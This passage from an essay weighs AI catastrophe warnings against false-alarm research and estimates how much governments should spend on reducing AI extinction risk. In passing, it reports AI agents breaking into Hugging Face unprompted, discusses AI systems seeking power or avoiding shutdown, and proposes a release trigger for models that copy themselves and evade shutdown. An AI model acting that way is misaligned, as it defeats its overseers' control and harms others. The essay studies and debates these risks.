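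The tornado studies are a poor guide to how large any effect would be for AI. A tornado warning comes from one agency and covers a small area, and within an hour or so everyone knows whether it was right. People have many chances to learn from experience, and sheltering takes a few minutes. AI warnings come from researchers, executives, protest groups and journalists, and may take decades to be proved right or wrong, or have no date. Households can't protect themselves from a superintelligence, so most AI warnings are meant to get governments to act, and officials may respond to false alarms quite differently from families.

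The problem of the shepherd and his neighbours also applies to catastrophic AI risk, with one change. If everyone would die, the difference in losses mostly disappears, but the burden of responding still differs enormously. A researcher can call for a halt in a single post, while an AI company would lose its business and a government might fear falling behind a rival. So a person who warns may favour action at a much lower probability of catastrophe than the people who would have to act, even if both agree on how likely it is. As with the shepherd, one answer is for those who want the precaution to help pay for it, for instance by compensating workers or firms that it would harm.

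Having many speakers also makes it harder to tell a serious alarm from a weak one. A listener who sees "the doomers" as one group will blame careful researchers for the claims of careless ones. The speaker who makes a dramatic warning gains attention, while everyone who warns about AI shares the resulting loss of trust. One organization can therefore exhaust the public's patience even if all the others are restrained.

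People's memories of AI warnings may have little to do with the actual record. Trainor and colleagues found that residents misjudged the number of false alarms even for tornadoes in their own county, and that those who trusted their local forecasters believed there had been fewer. People have far less information about AI predictions, so their view of the record probably depends even more on whom they already trust.

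People also care about why a warning failed. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning with no good basis, with some of them mentioning lies. This suggests, though neither survey tested it, that an AI researcher who explains afterwards why a warning was reasonable, or admits that it wasn't, might lose less trust than one who says nothing.

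### Probabilities and plain advice

If people resent false certainty, stating the probability may help. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this on 240 American students in their main experiment. In each of 100 rounds, a student could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the others. The probability of the loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. Some students saw only the probability, some only a recommendation ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), some both, and some neither.

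A student who knows only the average should always pay a cost of 25 and never pay a cost of 75. Bolton and Katok found that plain recommendations were better at keeping students to this default, but probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it when they should. Recommendations to depart from the default worked less well because students lost faith in them after false alarms. Showing the probability and the recommendation together gave most of the benefits of each. In a second study, explaining how the recommendations were made did not make up for leaving out the probabilities.

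These results favour warnings such as "there is a 10% chance of this, and here is what we think you should do". They also count against the common objection that hedged warnings fail to prompt action. The probabilities did better when people needed to depart from what they normally do, as they would to heed a warning of catastrophe.

But the objection still has some force. In the dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) found that people generally made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty, but noted that they sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk at all. People also tend to gamble when every option involves a loss. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 78% of participants rejected a programme under which 400 of 600 people would certainly die, preferring one with a two-thirds chance that all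 600 would die and a one-third chance that nobody would. A voter who thought an AI disaster quite likely might similarly gamble on it rather than accept the certain loss from slowing AI. But people tend to do the opposite when the probability of a loss is low, so a voter who did not dismiss a 1% chance of disaster altogether might well accept the loss from slowing AI to avoid it.

Stating a warning with certainty does not guarantee that people will heed it. LeClerc recalls that in 2008 officials ordered people on the Gulf Coast to evacuate before Hurricane Ike and warned of "certain death", but 40% of residents stayed. Those who survived also learned that the warning had been overstated.

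The numbers in the students' game were also correct, because the experimenters had set them. Nobody can guarantee that a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction is correct. Listeners who hear that estimate still learn that the speaker thinks survival is much more likely than not, which they wouldn't learn from "AI could kill us all". But they can't judge from the number alone whether the speaker's judgement is good.

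### Dates, grades and records

The writer who feared in 2023 that the alarm had come too early proposed making fewer specific forecasts. He wanted people to say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade. They could still argue for starting work at once, because it might arrive sooner and the problems will take years to solve. He also advised them to cooperate with people working on present harms, who by 2028 might seem to have been right.

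This approach would produce fewer embarrassing failures, but partly because nobody can test a warning without a date. One of Grace's readers complained that fear of crying wolf rewards this kind of vagueness. Another answered that people who make only untestable claims start with no credibility and never earn any. That seems too optimistic about audiences, since vague prophets have often had large followings, but it fairly describes how a careful listener should treat them.

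Speakers can give probabilities for several dates instead of predicting a single one. Someone could give a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and 15% by 2050, which acknowledges uncertainty and still lets others check whether the numbers change for good reasons. Speakers can also tie a warning to an event instead of a date. For example, they could say that governments should suspend a model's release if testers find that it can copy itself and evade shutdown. Critics can't call this a false alarm while the condition remains unmet, and the public can see when it has been met.

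Graded warnings would solve much of the shepherd's problem. If he had one shout for a 2% chance of a wolf and another for a 50% chance, the neighbours could get ready at the first and run up the hill at the second. American forecasters already distinguish a tornado "watch", which means conditions are favourable for one, from a "warning". For AI, a lower-grade warning might lead to funding for tests, and a higher-grade one to restrictions on a model. But a body that most people trusted would have to set the grades, or rival groups would each issue their own. Speakers would also be tempted to use the top grade too often, because it gets the most attention.

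Grace's remedy, scored track records, could distinguish careful speakers from careless ones, so that one group's mistakes did less damage to the others. But the scores would only influence people who saw them. The National Weather Service calculates its false-alarm ratio but does not actively publicize it, and residents' guesses of the ratio were far too low. Scored records would probably be most useful to officials and journalists, who choose which experts to consult and could look up each one's record.

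A warning may also lose credibility if the speaker's proposals seem too weak for the danger. In early 2026 Dario Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, which he thought might become extremely powerful within one or two years. He proposed starting with laws requiring companies to be transparent about their models, and adding binding rules once there was more evidence. Transformer objected that California had needed almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass a fairly light transparency law, so the binding rules would arrive too late on Amodei's own timetable. It argued that such timid proposals make it easy to dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf".

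The criticism is fair about the timetable. As a general rule, however, it would push people to make drastic demands just to prove their sincerity. Someone who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely, or who doubts that a stricter law would work, would probably make a modest request. Amodei gave the second kind of reason when he said that badly designed rules could turn into "safety theater". A speaker in his position can avoid some of the suspicion by saying in advance what evidence would lead him to ask for more.

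## How much a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending

Someone who agrees that a risk is worth acting on still has to decide how much to spend. The action threshold compares a precaution with doing nothing, but governments and charities always have other uses for their money. They need to know how much harm the next pound would prevent, and whether it would prevent more if spent on something else.

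How much to spend on a risk depends on how much of the expected loss the spending would prevent. A town might have an expected loss of £50 million from earthquakes and £1 million from burst pipes. If nobody can do anything more about earthquakes, and a £10,000 valve would prevent half of the burst pipes, the town should buy the valve.

### Two ways to spend £10 million

Suppose a country of 50 million people has £10 million to spend. Errors by diagnostic software will kill 200 hospital patients this year, and £10 million of extra checks would certainly save 20 of them. The country could instead fund research into preventing an AI catastrophe that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can worry about both dangers at once, as the headline experiments suggested, but the country can't spend the same money on both.

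The expected loss from the catastrophe is 500,000 lives, 2,500 times the loss from the software. But the research would remove only part of the risk. If p is the probability of the catastrophe and f is the fraction of that probability that £10 million of research would remove, the research saves 50,000,000 × p × f lives in expectation.

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | f = 0.001% | f = 0.01% | f = 0.1% |
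|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |

The research is the better choice if it saves more than 20 lives. At p = 1% and f = 0.01%, it saves 50. If either p or f is ten times too high, it saves only 5. Exaggerating what the research can achieve therefore distorts the comparison as much as exaggerating the danger does, although critics of AI warnings argue almost entirely about the danger. With f at 0.01%, p has to be above 0.4% for the research to be the better choice. Someone who accepted the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would choose the hospitals, because the research would save 19 lives and the hospitals 20.

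The answer can also change as the money is spent. If the first £10 million of research removes 0.01% of a 1% risk and the next £10 million removes only 0.002%, the first saves 50 lives and the second saves 10. A country with £20 million should split it equally between the research and the hospitals. So people can agree that AI catastrophe deserves more money than it gets now and still disagree about whether it deserves most of the budget.

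### Jones's estimate for the United States

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much a whole country should spend. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of saving one life. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones counts only people who are alive now. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though he admits there is little sense that this was the right amount.

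Jones's model makes three main assumptions about AI. The risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP a year.

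Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

However, Jones's baseline assumptions do not seem to support his result. If half of a 1% risk can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of that, the risk falls by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, this reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each person $85,000. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, would each yield only about 40 cents in benefits.

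The problem appears to be that the model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but weighs the benefit against only one year of lost consumption. In a rough recalculation that counts the lost consumption in all ten years, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, and spending is justified only if the risk is above about 2.4%.

The $100,000 is still correct, but it is what a person would pay to remove the whole risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates a similar quantity. It finds that even with a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year in exchange for certain safety, and it concludes that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. But no available measure guarantees safety, so the 10% is a ceiling, and how much less a government should spend depends on how far the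 money would reduce the risk.

Nobody has measured how effective this spending would be, so Jones's figure is a guess. It may well be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, because some obvious experiments are still unfunded. With a higher estimate of effectiveness, there would again be a case for large spending at the same 1% risk.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley begin with particular measures instead of a share of GDP. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of three risks over the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent and constant over time, the chance of at least one of these events in the next decade is about 1.85%. Shulman and Thornley define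 a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They list measures the US government could take, such as developing better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, strengthening nuclear treaties and funding AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

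1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

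The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If we also use a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The most important assumption is that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 points. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand versions of the world in 2025 that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is plausible, but it's a judgement, and it leaves little room for error. If the true reduction were 0.06 points, the list of measures would no longer be worth $400 billion on their cautious figures.

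It is also hard to tell from the total whether AI safety in particular is worth paying for. They itemise roughly $320 billion in costs, of which about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. On their cautious figures, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. With Ord's estimate, the AI spending would need to remove less than a five-hundredth of the AI risk for the decade, which looks easy. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.03% by 2050. On that estimate, the spending would need to remove about a seventh of the decade's risk, which would be ambitious for any research programme. (The superforecasters would presumably have given a somewhat higher figure for a disaster that killed only five billion people.)

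Jones's assumptions imply that $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points, roughly a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume for their list. The two calculations cover different threats, but most of the gap comes from different guesses about how much spending reduces risk.

### Thorstad on the probability

These calculations also depend on probabilities taken from other people, and the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for those probabilities are weak. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the claim that almost any advanced AI would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that finding something useful is different from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away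 with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many AI systems would want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

People who expect this often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One system trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly that gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad answers that the key collector was a very simple system, and that modern language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

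Another argument comes from a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a simplified model, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. "Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling an agent's values among the outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing made the swapped values very unlikely. Training could likewise make values that favour avoiding shutdown very unlikely in an AI.

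This is a good reply to the theorem, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, since a system can describe the right conduct and still behave badly. The month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. That was closer to robbing a bank than to seizing the world, so it supports the fear that AI agents will harm others in pursuit of a goal, but not the much stronger claim that Thorstad disputes.

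Thorstad's criticism matters for budgets, even though finding a flaw in an argument does not establish any particular probability for its conclusion. If the criticism persuades someone to lower p from 1% to 0.1%, the research in the example above saves 5 lives instead of 50, and the hospitals should get the money. Thorstad similarly concludes that work on poverty, global health and climate change looks more attractive as the estimated risk from AI falls.

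### Future generations and the arithmetic of survival

Some people justify spending on extinction risks by counting everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which adds up to 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations like this one inflate the benefit. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's total. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long would require keeping the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century, and people today have little control over the risks of the distant future.

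The other dangers that humanity faces also reduce the benefit of removing one of them. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 1%, that is 99 centuries. If r is 20%, it is only four, because something else will probably kill everyone soon. Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr, and surviving it is worth v/r (this century plus the expected ones after it). The gain is

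fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 20%. This is why Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. The result changes if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer, since survivors could then expect a very long future, though this assumption needs its own argument.

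Thorstad applies these corrections to a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. If the total risk of extinction is 20% a century and the spending affects only this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

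Thorstad adds that the future population may be small. Fertility has fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and he cites a projection that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if women eventually average 1.66 children.

These objections do not affect the main results of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, because neither relies on a vast future population. Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid relying on one. They think that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would have to impose enormous burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would remove it from office.

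### Pascal's mugging

People who do count future generations can reply to Thorstad that humanity might spread beyond the Earth. One estimate for a settled solar system is 10²⁷ future lives. Even if the chance of that is one in a trillion, it adds 10¹⁵ lives to the expected total, about 33,000 times as many as a future of 30 billion people. On this reasoning, even a sceptic has to act as though only the vast future mattered, unless they are almost perfectly certain it won't happen.

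Yudkowsky named the standard objection "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but if the victim thinks there is any chance that he isn't, the stranger can name a number of deaths so large that the expected loss exceeds five dollars. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

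In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet, and most people think Pascal should refuse, even if there is a tiny chance that the mugger would deliver. The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and set his own limit at roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, which was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next day.

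A limit like this gives odd results when small risks add up. A man who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day ignores a 3.6% chance of death every year. A government might consider 100 safety measures, each of which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. Under Buffon's limit it would reject each measure, although together they would lower the risk by half a percentage point.

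In a 2022 paper, Hayden Wilkinson defended following expected value even in extreme cases. A simple version of his main argument starts with saving one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better. Multiplying that probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten seems better again, and so on. Each step gives up very little probability for a much larger benefit, but after 2,000 steps the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 540 million. Anyone who prefers to save the one life for certain must either say which step was a mistake or accept that a series of improvements can end in something worse. A limit such as Monton's identifies a step, but it is hard to believe that lowering a probability by a hundredth of its value could suddenly make an enormous benefit worthless.

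So either option has awkward consequences, and philosophers have not agreed on which to accept. Decisions about AI may not require a choice between them.

### Whether the AI estimates are that small

The published estimates of extinction from AI are far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is 1 in 263, about three times an average American's chance of dying in a car accident over a decade, and few people think that chance is too small to justify wearing a seat belt. Physicists and philosophers have argued seriously about much smaller risks. Tegmark and Bostrom described a risk of one in a trillion per year that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth as "reassuringly small", and *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that even this would be far out of line with the standards for radiation. Spread evenly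 over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate for AI is about 50 million times that risk.

A sceptic could respond that the estimates are exaggerated and the real probability is one in a quadrillion. It would be difficult to justify such confidence. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that an argument for a tiny probability may itself contain a mistake. Suppose that a safety report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is badly wrong, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

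0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times what the report claims. To reach one in a quadrillion for AI, a sceptic would need to be almost certain that the argument for safety had no flaw. This doesn't show that the risk is high, since the correction depends on how dangerous things would be if the report were wrong, and that number is usually another guess.

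The probabilities become very small again, though, for a single donor. If $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as Shulman and Thornley assume, then $1,000 lowers it by about 1 in 400 billion. Buffon would have ignored so small a chance. But a taxpayer's $1,000 is just as unlikely to decide a war, and nobody treats funding the army as a case of Pascal's mugging. A government decides for all its taxpayers, so it should consider what the whole programme would achieve. An individual donor can also judge the donation as a share of the programme, as people do when they give to medical research that will probably fail.

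The size of the benefit matters as well. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a life, which is too little to justify large government spending. The case for spending on AI safety becomes a Pascal's mugging only if it depends on both a minute probability and an astronomical number of future people. Arguments based on a 1% risk to living people may be wrong, but they are ordinary arguments about risk.

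### How the British government ranks unlike threats

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments have to prioritise, and that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. Britain does some of its prioritising publicly in the National Risk Register, whose main list of emergencies was last revised in 2025. In it, officials compare threats as different as floods, terrorist attacks and the failure of the electricity grid.

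For each threat they describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible enough to plan for. They place it in one of five bands for likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and one of five for impact. Likelihood is measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. Impact includes deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. They rate a pandemic as 5% to 25% likely, with the highest impact, "catastrophic".

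AI has no score of its own because the register covers acute risks, meaning events that could need an emergency response. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that develops gradually and makes other threats worse. This is reasonable for disinformation or cybercrime but fits an AI takeover badly, since a takeover might develop gradually and then happen very suddenly.

If officials did try to score extinction by AI, the result would depend on whose estimate they used. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 5% over five years, which would put AI in the same band as a pandemic. The AI experts in the tournament estimated 0.02% by 2030, which would put it in the lowest band.

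The impact scale would not help much either, because its highest band begins at about 1,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed everybody would both count as catastrophic. This makes sense for a document meant to help hospitals and councils prepare, since a council can't prepare for extinction. But readers can't use the register to compare expected losses. They also can't tell from a threat's position what an extra pound of spending would achieve. A flood with a modest score may deserve more money than a pandemic if nobody has built a cheap flood wall.

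### Measures that pay for themselves now

A government can avoid much of the argument about probabilities by starting with measures that would be worthwhile even if no AI catastrophe were coming. Shulman and Thornley show how this works for pandemics. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. Reducing that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures cost. Those measures include vaccines and detection systems that would also help if someone used AI to design a pathogen.

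Better computer security for hospitals and compulsory reporting of AI accidents have a similar advantage. They address harms that already happen, so money spent on them would not be wasted even if every estimate of extinction risk were a hundred times too high.

Measures chosen because they help now may do little about the worst danger. Better hospital security, for example, would not stop a superintelligence that tried to disempower humanity. Research into controlling such a system has few present benefits to justify its cost, so its value does depend on p and f. But Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over ten years comes to only about $3 a year for each American, and some of the research would probably make existing products more reliable.

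### What a pause would cost

Pausing the development of more capable AI would be far more expensive, mainly because it would delay the benefits. Shulman and Thornley mention cures for diseases as one benefit that very cautious regulation might delay.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated risk of extinction could matter when deciding whether to pause AI development. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that a one-year pause would delay this by a year. Six million people would then die whom AI would have saved. With eight billion people alive, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Someone who put the risk at 10% should therefore support the pause if it would remove even a hundredth of that risk, while someone who put it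 at 0.38% should support it only if it would remove about a fifth.

The medical benefit and the delay are both invented figures, and the result changes in proportion to them. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, the pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.0075 percentage points. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, but most people who die of disease are old, and extinction would kill children too. Counting years of life instead would make the pause look better.

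Losing medical progress is probably worse than losing income. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), an earlier paper by Jones found that explosive growth from AI justifies a risk of extinction only if people who are already rich still gain a great deal from extra consumption, or if people expect to live much longer. Someone with ten times as much money can't enjoy ten times as many dinners, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

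How much risk a pause would remove is also uncertain. In his interview with Gilson, Jones described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company thinks that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it is safer than its rivals anyway. A pause by one company might therefore have most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits. Economists disagree even about a pause that everyone observed. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may be safer, because humanity would spend less time in a dangerous period before it could afford better protection. He also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that delaying a powerful technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

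The value of a pause depends largely on what people would do with the extra time. If safety research progressed, the danger might be smaller when development resumed. If researchers needed more capable models to learn anything useful, or if companies kept stockpiling chips and then raced to catch up, a year's delay might achieve very little. A government that can't tell which is more likely could still pay for the inspectors and chip records needed to enforce a pause. These would cost a tiny fraction of what the pause would, and without them a later decision to stop would probably fail.
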